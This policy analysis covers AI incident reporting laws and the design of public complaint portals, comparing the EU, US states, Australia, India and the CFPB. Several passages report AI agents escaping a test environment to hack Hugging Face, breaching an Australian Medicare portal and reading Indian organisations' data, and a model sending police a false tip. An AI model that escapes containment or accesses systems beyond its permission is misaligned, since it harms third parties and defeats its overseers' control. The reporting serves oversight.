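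Vague reporting rules have done more damage than rushed reporting or a high volume of reports. When American rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or said they had nothing to do with safety. One manufacturer later recalled its vehicles for the problems it had disputed. Kesari's study found a similar pattern in data breaches. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then failed to report thefts even when the thief had taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

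### The duties in Europe and three American states

The table compares the main duties. In the American laws, "frontier" developers are those that build the most capable models.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Can the public report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | Promptly, with an outer limit of 15 days and less for the gravest cases | National market surveillance authority | Not as an incident; people can complain of a breach |
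| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | Without undue delay | EU AI Office | Not as an incident; people can complain of a breach |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | The state | No general channel described; a separate portal serves AI workers |
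| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | The state | No channel described |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents, and the published text gives 2 August 2026 as its start date. But in July the EU amended the act through a regulation known as the AI Omnibus. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and education, to 2 December 2027. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the obligations for AI inside products such as medical devices now start on 2 August 2028.

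It is unclear whether the Omnibus also postponed Article 73, but it probably makes little practical difference. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, says the postponement covers the provisions that define the legal framework for high-risk systems. Until those provisions apply, a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on. So the rejected applicant shouldn't expect incident reports about hiring software before December 2027.

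The guidance is also unfinished. The European Commission published a draft for comment in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*). Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but no final version seems to have appeared. Providers therefore have to decide for themselves which incidents count as "serious".

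The duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models is further along. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the act's rules for such models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If the parent's child became seriously ill after following a chatbot's advice, a developer that learned of it might have to tell the AI Office, but the parent would gain little directly. The EU's separate rights to complain, and in some cases to get an explanation, are closer to what an affected person needs.

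Of the four jurisdictions, only California lets the public report to the same office as developers, though its definition leaves out all three invented cases. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argue that the state must make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents. They say that how it sorts that information is one of the early choices that will shape the law's effects for years.

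New York and Illinois give developers less time to report than California does. But both states use essentially California's definition (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*), so they will probably receive the same few reports sooner. In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, opened a portal for AI workers, who could use it to report a fault that their company has decided not to report.

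Short deadlines also do not make detection faster. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. California's deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident. Even if the tip had qualified as a reportable incident, Anthropic could have met a 15-day deadline although the police had held a false lead for more than two months.

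### A breach below California's threshold

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI tools and data. California officials said the incident didn't meet the reporting threshold in the state's law on critical safety incidents at frontier developers (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

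A break-in that injures nobody can easily fall short of SB 53's definition, even if it is alarming evidence of what the agents can do. Fischer and Presta write that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, which Newsom vetoed. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

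California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then took another route, suing OpenAI on 16 November under the state's Unfair Competition Law, as *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) describes. He wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and impose civil penalties. He also complained that the company had failed to provide detailed information on dozens of other incidents.

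So the state learned of the breach through disclosure that its reporting law did not require, and is suing under a general business law. The lawsuit complicates the argument about candour, because OpenAI had published an account of the breach and allowed outsiders to investigate it. Other companies may conclude that they should disclose less, though Bonta sued over the breach and the safeguards, not the disclosure, and OpenAI could hardly have kept a break-in at another company secret forever.

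In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office. Fischer and Presta report that the office considered the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. There are two separate reasons to doubt whether OpenAI had to report at all.

One reason is that the hack arguably caused none of the harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. The other reason is that the act may not cover models that escape while a company is still testing them, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

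Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. Euractiv reported in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* that OpenAI filed no formal report on a later security incident involving RubyGems. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

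The same company notified the authorities of one incident and filed no formal report on another. When the threshold is this unclear, the developer's own reading of the law largely decides what the regulator formally receives. The European definition is still better for an affected person than California's, because it covers violations of rights and injuries to individuals, while California's leaves out most of the harms an ordinary user could suffer.

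### GovAI's proposed reforms

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara's September 2026 policy brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), starts from the same breach. Kara notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, hacked companies and government evaluators, which he takes as a sign of important gaps in the existing reporting duties.

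Two of his seven proposals would expand what developers must report to include near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Together, these changes would have covered the Hugging Face breach without any argument about whether it was serious enough or whether the model was on the market.

Three more of Kara's proposals concern finding the cause of an incident. He wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, which the EU doesn't currently require. He also wants rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to establish which agent took an action. The last of these might help the public more than anything else on his list, because if an unknown agent deletes someone's files, they can't complain to the right company until somebody finds out whose agent it was.

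Under the remaining two, governments would pilot "safe harbor" arrangements, which would legally protect companies that report early and candidly, and developers would have to plan how to fix failures. Someone would check that they had done it and share the lessons across the industry.

The safe harbor proposal deserves the most attention because whether it is worthwhile depends on which protection a government offers. Protection from a regulator's fine would make little difference to an affected person, but protection from private lawsuits could take away their compensation.

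Even with all seven reforms, the reporting duty would fall on frontier developers. It wouldn't cover a small vendor whose hiring software rejects people unfairly, and the parent's near miss would count only if the developer found out about it. A public reporting channel would have to cover these cases.

### New proposals in late 2026

According to Hoefer, the White House task force that demanded immediate disclosure in October 2026 has put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. No federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts, so for now they face mainly political pressure to comply.

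Three federal agencies published more detailed voluntary practices the same month. These include channels for reporting near misses as well as incidents. The agencies also ask developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, analyse root causes and strengthen controls before restarting a system. Following these practices could produce much better explanations of failures than a bare notice would.

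Members of the public benefit indirectly. The new channels were designed for control incidents, and the guidance excludes actions that mainly result from an adversary's instructions from that category. If the clinic's assistant leaked test results after reading a hidden message, the leak would not count, even though it could badly harm the patient. Hoefer also doesn't describe any way for the patient to report the leak herself.

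Australia's proposals came after an OpenAI agent breached a portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A duty to report to a named recipient by staged deadlines would have made clear whom OpenAI had to tell and left it no excuse to wait until its investigation was finished.

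A rapid review has since recommended that Australia consider mandatory reporting, and iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the government has also proposed a new regulator. The review's recommendation is only to consider a duty, and neither step helps affected Australians yet. A regulator that took complaints could help them, as could a duty to tell the people affected as well as the government. If the new body only receives developers' notices, Australians harmed by a deepfake or a wrong dose will still have to find the right agency from the government's existing list.

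On 28 October 2026, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested that interested parties and countries launch a pilot for reporting AI incidents, beginning with a "practical and flexible approach", according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* (2026). Cross-border reporting is worth trying, since the Medicare case involved an American company's agent and an Australian government website. But the suggestion doesn't by itself give anyone a place to report harm or a right to an answer. A Singaporean depicted in a sexual deepfake would do better to go to the country's existing Online Safety Commission. The pilot would help that person only if it eventually let one country's regulator get information from a company in another country, or get it to act.

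## Taking in a report and sending it to the right authority

Developers who must report incidents have lawyers and engineers to fill in the form, but a public channel has to work for a worried parent with a phone. The parent knows what the chatbot answered and what the child swallowed, but probably not which model version was running or which agency is responsible. An office will lose reports if it demands those details at the start, though it may need to obtain them later to have anything useful to pass on.

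### The OECD's 29 criteria

The OECD's common reporting framework is the closest thing to a standard form. Perset and colleagues collected 88 candidate criteria from the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, the OECD's portal for product recalls, and its monitor of AI incidents in the news. They kept ten criteria that appeared in at least three of these four sources, and added 19 to cover important details the ten left out.

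Seven of the 29 are mandatory:

- a title;
- a description of the incident;
- the AI system's connection to the incident;
- information about the person submitting the report;
- supporting material;
- the severity;
- the type of harm.

The date, the country, the product's name and version, and the organisation behind it are all optional. That is reasonable for a database, where an undated report can still add to what analysts know about a type of harm. It works less well for an office that forwards reports, because staff need to know which company to contact. Perset and colleagues let other forms make more fields mandatory. A portal should at least ask everyone for the name of the app, website or organisation, and accept "I don't know".

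Two of the mandatory fields are harder to fill in than they look. The options for severity run from "hazard" to "disaster", so a parent who caught the wrong dose in time would have to know that the OECD calls a near miss a hazard. The question about how the AI system was connected to the event has six categories, and people can choose more than one. A wrong dose fits "direct cause", which includes erroneous output. But the framework's example of overreliance is a doctor who accepts a wrong treatment from a diagnostic tool, so a parent who trusted the chatbot might feel obliged to tick overreliance too. Some parents would abandon the form rather than blame themselves. Staff can judge the connection later from the description.

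The table sorts the main fields by who is likely to know the answer.

| OECD field | Who can usually answer | When to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Description, date, country, supporting material | The person reporting | On the first form |
| Product and organisation | The person reporting, though often not the version or the software vendor | On the first form, with staff filling gaps |
| Severity, type of harm, connection to the AI system | Staff, using the description | Not directly |
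| Steps to reproduce the incident | Sometimes the person reporting | In a follow-up |
| Breadth of deployment, action taken since | The developer or deployer | After forwarding |
| Role of the training data, the model or several interacting systems | Mainly the developer | After forwarding |

None of the 29 criteria covers what the person wants to happen. That omission makes sense in a data standard, but this may be the most useful question on a portal, because someone who wants an image removed needs a different office from someone who wants compensation.

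The framework's choices may spread. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, writes that the framework prompted work on incident standards at the standards bodies ETSI and ISO. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, one of the framework's four sources.

### A shorter first form

A first form could have six questions:

1. Is anyone in danger now?
2. What happened?
3. Which app, website or organisation was involved?
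4. When did it happen, and is it still going on?
5. What would you like to happen next?
6. How can we reach you, and with whom may we share your report?

Later questions would depend on these answers. Staff would ask the parent for the child's age and weight and the strength of the medicine. They would ask the job applicant whether anyone at the employer had been in touch, and they would ask the person in the deepfake where the image is.

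A short form has drawbacks. Some people will never answer the follow-up questions, and those who do will probably have more time or a more serious grievance, so the detailed reports may not be typical. Staff also have to sort free text into categories, and two of them may classify the same report differently. A longer form avoids some of this work, but it collects nothing from people who give up halfway. Losing reports seems the greater danger for a channel as little used as South Korea's, while an office that receives thousands of reports a day might reasonably ask for more detail at the start.

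### Saving the evidence

People should save evidence before they complain, because an uploader can delete a post and a company can change its chatbot overnight. The portal should give this advice at the top of the form.

For a chatbot, the person should keep the whole conversation, since the answer may depend on something they typed much earlier. They should note the time and time zone, the product's name, and any version or model shown on the screen. They should also record the settings, such as whether web search was on, whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, and whether the user had given it standing instructions. The parent should also photograph the medicine's packet, because five millilitres may be safe at one strength and too much at another. Even with these details, the same question may get a different answer the next time, so one failed attempt to reproduce the error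 doesn't prove that the parent was mistaken.

The applicant should keep the job advertisement, the application and the rejection email. The web address of the application page is also worth saving because it sometimes shows which vendor supplied the software.

Finding the cause usually requires the company's logs as well. A chatbot's logs may show which version of the model answered, what hidden instructions the company had given it, and which web pages it retrieved. An engineer could then tell whether the model made up the dose or copied it from a bad website, which are faults that need different fixes. In the applicant's case, the logs might show a score, a cut-off, and whether anyone opened the application.

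Sometimes the person or organisation affected doesn't know that something happened. In October 2026, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, said AI agents had read data at Indian organisations that could not detect the access themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *CERT-In Says AI Agents Read Personal Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026).

Companies often delete logs on a schedule, so the office should, with the person's consent, ask the company on the day the report arrives to preserve the relevant ones, before anyone has decided whether the report is right. It should also ask for user complaints, bug reports and similar records, as well as incident reports. McGregor observes that many companies wary of recording harms still collect these "incident analogues". Otherwise, a company holding fifty complaints about fever medicine could truthfully answer that it has no incident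 reports about it.

### Anonymity, children and illegal images

The OECD requires submitters to give an email address, which will deter some people. A portal can instead issue a case number and a password. Staff leave questions in the case file, and the person logs in to answer them without giving a name.

This works for reporting a wrong dose, but the applicant has to give the employer a name to get a review. The form should therefore ask for separate consent for each recipient. *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025) suggests further protecting a national database by removing identifying details, limiting what officials may use the data for, and giving each official access only to what their role requires.

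Children need their own way to report. The OECD's list of affected groups includes children, but the field is optional, so an office that collected only the mandatory fields might not learn that a child was at risk. The form should ask whether the report concerns someone under 18. It should also let a child make a first report without a parent's permission, because some children will be too ashamed to tell a parent, and sometimes the parent is responsible for the harm. A child who reports a sexual deepfake of themselves should be able to reach a trained person quickly by phone or chat.

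The portal must not invite people to upload illegal images. In many countries it is a crime to possess or send sexual images of children, and some of these laws also cover images made with AI. Someone who uploads such an image as evidence could break the law, and so could an official who handles it without authority. The safest design is to turn off uploads for all reports of sexual images and ask for the web address, the account name and the time of the post. If a child may be involved, the portal should tell people not to save a copy and pass the address straight to the police or another body with legal authority to examine the image. This fits the OECD's framework, which accepts text and web addresses as supporting material. Turning off uploads also spares adults from sending another copy of an intimate image to a stranger.

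### Triage

Triage depends on judging urgency, which is how soon somebody has to act to prevent further harm, and severity, which is how bad the harm is or could plausibly become. The table applies both to the three invented cases and some variations, with time limits chosen for illustration.

| Time to act | Severe harm | Less severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Now | The child has taken too much medicine, or the parent isn't sure. Show emergency and poison helplines immediately. | Not used: treat any possible danger to life as severe. |
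| Same day | A sexual deepfake is online. Or the parent caught the wrong dose, but the chatbot still gives it to others. | Someone has posted an embarrassing but non-sexual fake image of the person. |
| Within a week | Software has rejected the applicant, who may soon lose the chance of a review. | The rejection is old, and the applicant only wants somebody to record it. |

Emergencies can't wait in the queue. If someone answers yes to the question about danger, the next screen should show the local emergency number and a poison helpline, without making the parent finish the form first. This has to happen automatically, since there may be no staff reading reports at night. Staff can ask for the remaining details once the child is safe.

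The parent's near miss ranks as high as the deepfake because other parents can still get the same answer. If staff judged severity only by the harm already done, they would rank the near miss last, and a fault that could poison a child might wait months, as the entries in South Korea's contest did.

The applicant's case gets more urgent with time, because the employer may fill the job or a legal deadline for complaining may pass. If staff always take the most urgent new report first, they may never reach the applicant's report, so they need to review the ranking of older reports regularly.

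Staff should treat a report as severe when they can't tell how serious it is. This may waste some staff time, but that is better than underrating a report and risking someone's health. They should lower the rating as soon as they learn that the report is less serious. If nobody lowers the ratings, every report ends up marked urgent and staff can't use the ratings to decide which to handle first.

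### Three cases on Australia's help page

After triage, somebody has to find the right agency. The Australian Government's help page leaves this to the person who was harmed. It divides AI harms among these bodies:

- **Online safety:** the eSafety Commissioner, for online abuse, including the sharing of intimate images, and for illegal content.
- **Cyber security:** the Australian Cyber Security Centre, for cybercrime, incidents and vulnerabilities.
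- **Consumer protection:** the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), for consumer problems, scams and unsafe products.
- **Privacy:** the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, for privacy complaints and data breaches.
- **Work:** Safe Work Australia and local regulators for health and safety, and the Fair Work Ombudsman for workplace rights.
- **Human rights:** the Australian Human Rights Commission, for discrimination and breaches of human rights.

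The person in the deepfake has the easiest route, because eSafety takes reports of this kind of abuse and comes first on the page. They may still need a second agency. If the uploader broke into an account to steal the original photo, the theft is a matter for the cyber security centre. If a company mishandled the photo, the person may also have a privacy complaint.

The parent has a harder choice. The page lists no emergency number, so it is of little use while the child is in danger. Afterwards, the ACCC looks like the best fit, but the parent must decide whether a chatbot's wrong answer is a "consumer issue" or an "unsafe product", which the page lists separately. The page doesn't mention the Therapeutic Goods Administration, Australia's medicines regulator, which would know whether the dose was dangerous but may have no power over a general-purpose chatbot.

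A job applicant rejected by software could complain to three agencies: the Human Rights Commission about discrimination, the Fair Work Ombudsman about workplace rights, or the privacy regulator about the handling of personal data. The right choice depends on why the software rejected the application, which the applicant doesn't know. A cautious applicant would therefore file with at least two agencies, describing the same events in each one's preferred format.

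The page could easily start with situations, such as "a computer turned down my job application", and name the agency to try first for each. It could also help people write one account that they can save and send to several agencies.

### Links or forwarding

Under a "no wrong door" rule, whichever office a person contacts first gets the case to the right one. The idea is familiar from health and social services. No published study seems to compare this approach with a page of links for AI harms, so the argument for it rests mainly on reasoning.

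A page of links is cheap, quick to publish and holds no personal data, and people can decide who reads their story. Its main weakness is that the government can count clicks but can't tell whether the applicant found the right agency or gave up. South Korea's regulator could at least count the reports that companies left unanswered.

A report can be forwarded between agencies without any of them accepting it. To prevent this, the first office should keep responsibility until another agency confirms in writing that it has taken the case. The receiving agency should have a few days to accept the case or send it back with a reason. The person who reported the harm should be able to follow the case under one number. When two agencies have a role, one should lead and both should work from the same account of what happened.

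All this takes staff, agreements between agencies, and sometimes a change in the law to let them share personal data. A government that can't afford to do this for every report could start with cases like the applicant's, where people are most likely to choose wrongly, and provide links for the rest. South Korea's planned portal might use links or transfers, since "connecting" people to an agency could mean either.

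### Harms that no agency expects

Forwarding a report also depends on some agency being responsible for dealing with that kind of harm. The United Kingdom leaves most AI regulation to existing regulators, each in its own field. In *AI incident reporting*, written in 2024 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British non-profit, Shaffer Shane argued that this left a gap. He accepted that some regulators would collect some incident reports, but thought they would probably miss the new kinds of harm that the most capable models cause.

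He listed four types of incident that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) would struggle to see:

- failures in highly capable general models, such as bias or agents acting against their users' intentions;
- errors in the government's own AI, such as wrongly stopping someone's benefits or misgrading exams;
- misuse, for example in disinformation campaigns or the development of biological weapons;
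- harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists, which people may trust deeply and tell a great deal about themselves.

The last type shows the difficulty. Suppose an AI companion encourages a lonely user to stop taking prescribed medication. A medicines regulator may conclude that the companion isn't a medical device, a privacy regulator may find no misuse of data, and an online safety regulator may find no illegal content. All three could be right, which would leave no authority to handle the report.

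Shaffer Shane recommended that DSIT start by having the government report incidents in its own public services, perhaps by extending an existing standard under which public bodies describe their algorithms. He also wanted DSIT to ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps were, and to build a team that could monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly with a pilot database.

No national AI incident channel seems to have followed, so his central concern probably still stands. But his list predicted what regulators would miss, and nobody has counted the actual gaps. A portal's staff could produce that count with little extra work by recording every report that no agency would accept. Someone at the portal should also stay responsible for these reports, contact the company directly, and tell ministers which gaps recur.

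### India's plans for a national database

India's proposals are meant to combine specialist regulators with a national record. Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* describes an early plan for a central database of AI failures in sectors such as telecommunications and power.

In October 2025, Raju and Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras proposed a much broader system. An independent ombudsman would run a federated database, in which regional and sector bodies keep their own records and a national body can search and combine them. Organisations would have to report some incidents, the public could report voluntarily, and software would collect cases from news and court documents. People harmed by AI would complain first to the organisation responsible and could then go to a national body. This second step would help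 the person harmed more than a database would, because it includes an independent review.

The government adopted part of this approach a month later in the IT ministry's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which the government's press office, PIB, summarised in *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026). The guidelines recommend a national, federated mechanism for reporting AI incidents, with preparation in the short term and a working database in the medium term. They also call for accessible complaint procedures with timely resolution. According to Lexplosion's *MeitY issues India AI Governance Guidelines introducing a coordinated oversight structure*, individuals as well as companies and regulators would be able to report incidents, and complaint channels would work in several languages.

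Agarwal and Nene (2026) point out in *A federated architecture for sector-led AI governance* that nobody has defined the practical mechanisms for a system with many separate databases, and warn that this could lead to under-reporting in power and telecommunications. If each sector designs its own form first, the national body may be unable to combine the answers. Agreeing on a small set of shared fields before anyone builds the databases would prevent much of this, and the OECD's framework could be useful here.

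For now, reporting is growing sector by sector. On 30 October 2026 the telecommunications regulator, TRAI, proposed that operators report serious AI incidents and be responsible for the results of AI they buy from vendors (Baburajan, 2026, *TRAI Proposes AI Guidelines for Telecom Operators*). The vendor rule would help customers, who could complain to their phone company without knowing who wrote its software. TRAI took comments until 27 November but had not yet said how quickly operators must report, according to Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*.

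Cybersecurity is further ahead. Organisations must report AI-related cybersecurity incidents to CERT-In within six hours, according to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). In September, IT ministry sources said this duty covers AI agents that exceed their tasks and that the ministry was tightening the deadlines and the rules on what reports must contain, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026).

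McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, because governments already know how to collect security data and companies resist it less than a public record of harms. He would clearly label the data as covering only security. This is sound advice for starting a database, but it leaves the parent and the applicant waiting for a second stage that may never come. Opening the complaint channel at the same time would avoid that, since the channel can work without the database.

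Some Indian specialists want reports to be backed by stronger powers. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing company AiEnsured calls for an independent regulator that can investigate incidents and order fixes. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, would keep rules voluntary for model developers for now but make them binding on organisations that use AI in areas such as hiring, credit and public services. His proposal would do more for the rejected applicant, because that dispute is with the employer.

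The government has moved towards legislation since then. On 23 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that AI's risks now justify a law, months after the government said it didn't need a general AI law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). He promised a consultation paper by early November. The paper was still late on 6 December, and the ministry blamed developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

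## Getting the company to answer

Even when a report reaches the right office, that office usually needs a company to act on it. South Korea's media regulator can only ask, and companies answered about a quarter of the reports it forwarded. American financial companies face a deadline and answer nearly every complaint their federal regulator sends them, but more than half of those answers give the customer only an explanation. A deadline might have led companies to answer many more of the South Korean reports, but it wouldn't by itself have made them correct a chatbot.

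### The American complaint system

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency that protects customers of banks, lenders, debt collectors and credit reporting agencies. People can complain online, by telephone or by post. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) and WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) describe the steps that follow:

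1. The bureau sends the complaint to the company, in 97% of cases within a day.
2. The company checks that the person is its customer and replies to both the person and the bureau within 15 calendar days. If it needs longer, it sends an interim explanation and then a final reply within 60 days.
3. The company chooses a category that describes how it closed the complaint.
4. The bureau enters the complaint in a public database, without personal details.
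5. The customer can give feedback on the reply.

There are three main categories. "Closed with monetary relief" means the company reports a refund or another payment. "Closed with non-monetary relief" covers steps such as correcting a credit report, restoring access to an account or stopping a debt collector's calls. "Closed with explanation" means the customer received a written answer but no relief. A company can also return a complaint without a full answer, for example if it suspects fraud or has already answered the same complaint.

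Companies have several reasons to reply. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that created the bureau, requires the large banks under its supervision to respond in time. Anyone can see in the database which companies were late. The bureau can also investigate and sue. Replying is fairly easy too, because a bank can look up the customer's account and answer through the bureau's portal. Nobody seems to have measured how much each of these raises the response rate, so a government that copied only the deadline might get far fewer replies.

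In 2025, companies missed the deadline for 31% of student loan complaints, compared with less than 1% of all complaints. For private student loans, the share of missed deadlines had doubled to about 20% in one reporting year, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Private Education Loan Ombudsman Receives Record Number of Complaints*.

### Answered on time, closed without relief

The CFPB received about 6.6 million complaints in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. It sent 6.0 million of them to more than 4,000 companies, which answered 99.6% on time. The table shows what customers of some of these companies got.

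| Product | Money | Other relief | Explanation only | No timely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All products | under 1% | 37% | 53% | under 1% |
| Credit reporting | under 1% | 40% | 51% | under 1% |
| Credit cards | 12% | 19% | 63% | under 1% |
| Checking and savings accounts | 10% | 5% | 83% | under 1% |
| Money transfers and virtual currency | 2% | 2% | 94% | 1% |
| Mortgages | 2% | 3% | 91% | 1% |
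| Student loans | under 1% | 1% | 66% | 31% |

The remaining complaints in each row are ones that companies returned or were still reviewing.

The overall figure for money is easy to misread because credit reporting accounts for 88% of all complaints, and people who complain about a credit report usually want an error corrected. Checking and savings accounts produced under 2% of the complaints but 57% of the money. A bank customer disputing a fee will therefore learn more from the row for bank accounts than from the total.

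An explanation is sometimes the right answer, because a customer may have misread the contract and a company that owes nothing shouldn't have to pay. The bureau's reviewers also found that when companies chose the wrong category, they most often chose "explanation" for customers who had received relief, so the true relief rate may be slightly higher than the table shows. Still, the 99.6% figure doesn't show that 94% of people complaining about money transfers got only an explanation.

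Inside Mortgage Finance's *Inside the CFPB* (2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren put the relief rate at 5% as of November, far below the bureau's 37% for the full year. The two figures probably cover different periods or count relief differently.

If the same rules applied to chatbots, the developer could write to the parent within two days that its product sometimes makes mistakes and that users should ask a doctor about medicines. It could mark the report "closed with explanation" and keep a perfect record for timeliness while the chatbot went on telling other parents the wrong dose.

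### Fewer staff and many more complaints

The Trump administration has been shrinking the bureau since early 2025. WTOP reported in May 2026 that the workforce had fallen from about 1,700 to under 1,200 and that Congress had cut the cap on the bureau's funding by nearly half. The bureau's latest proposal would leave 556 employees. The team that handles complaints would have 81 of them, 40% fewer than it had at the start of 2025.

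A backlog of 16,000 complaints reportedly built up in early 2025, but over the whole year the bureau still forwarded complaints quickly and companies still replied on time. These steps probably need few people. It takes many more people to read the replies, check whether customers received the promised corrections and pursue companies that repeatedly mistreat people. If the bureau did less of that work, its timeliness figures wouldn't show it.

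Payments may be an early sign of such a decline. Complaints rose by 108% from 2024 to 2025, while the money companies paid out rose by only 12%, to about $105 million. Former CFPB employees suspect that companies feel less pressure to pay because they expect the bureau to do nothing. They may be right, but almost all of the growth came from complaints about credit reporting, and companies pay money in only about one in 5,000 of those. The average payment per complaint would therefore have fallen even if banks had treated their own customers as before.

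The bureau blames much of the growth on credit repair firms, which charge people to clean up their credit records and can file the same complaint many times. It also says large language models and AI agents now help these firms flood the system. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints in 2025 because they suspected fraud. But one credit reporting agency returned more than 90% of these, so it is hard to tell how much of the total was fraud and how much reflects the way that agency looks for it.

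In response, the bureau now tells people to dispute an error with the credit reporting agency before complaining, and it plans stricter identity checks. In February 2026 it added a warning in capital letters to the portal, which consumer groups think will put off people with real grievances. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports a further overhaul in June.

An AI safety portal could easily be flooded in the same way, since a chatbot can write hundreds of complaints with little effort. Requiring people to contact the company first would filter out some of them, but it would also delay urgent reports. The office would learn about a wrong medicine dose, for example, only after the company had replied. Merging near-identical reports and checking the identity of people who file unusually many would do less harm.

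### The argument over unverified complaints

For more than a decade, customers could choose to have the CFPB publish their complaints in their own words. On 14 August 2026 the bureau stopped publishing these narratives and the charts that went with them. It argued that publishing them could mislead readers and unfairly hurt companies' reputations, because the accounts were unverified, one-sided and unrepresentative, and didn't always describe a breach of the law.

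In *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database*, Pluta (2026) disputes each point. The database had a field, added at the companies' request, where they could give their side. A narrative became public only after the company had confirmed that the writer was a real customer, a check that most online reviews never go through. The database was meant to inform the public, so a complaint could be worth reading even if it described nothing illegal.

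Pluta is more persuasive on one-sidedness than on verification. Confirming that somebody has an account doesn't confirm that the bank did what they describe, but readers could allow for that if the site labelled the narratives clearly. Without the narratives, readers lose details that the categories leave out. In *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move*, Jacobs (2026) describes using them repeatedly as a reporter at ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, because people's accounts often pointed to larger trends. The National Consumer Law Center objects in *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database* that the public has lost data it needs to hold companies accountable. The bureau still keeps the old narratives in its online reading room but won't add new ones.

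AI portals can't simply copy the bureau's identity check. A developer may have no record of someone who used its chatbot without an account, and the person in the deepfake was never a customer of the company behind the image tool. For some faults, the portal's staff could instead try to reproduce the problem, publish what they confirm and mark other reports as unconfirmed.

### Texas can demand information

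South Korea's regulator asks for a reply, and the CFPB's rules set a deadline for one. Texas goes further in one respect by letting its attorney general demand documents about an AI system after a single complaint. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* grants this power and took effect on 1 January 2026.

The act requires the attorney general to run an online complaint channel for consumers. If a complaint alleges a violation of the act, the attorney general may issue a civil investigative demand, a formal legal order to hand over information. It can cover:

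- the system's purpose and how the company uses it;
- the types of data used for training and as inputs;
- the outputs and the measures of performance;
- known limitations;
- monitoring and safeguards after release;
- other documents reasonably necessary for the investigation.

Most of these items are "high-level" descriptions, which wouldn't show why a chatbot gave one parent a particular dose. The last item could include the logs of that conversation, if the attorney general asked for them before the company deleted them.

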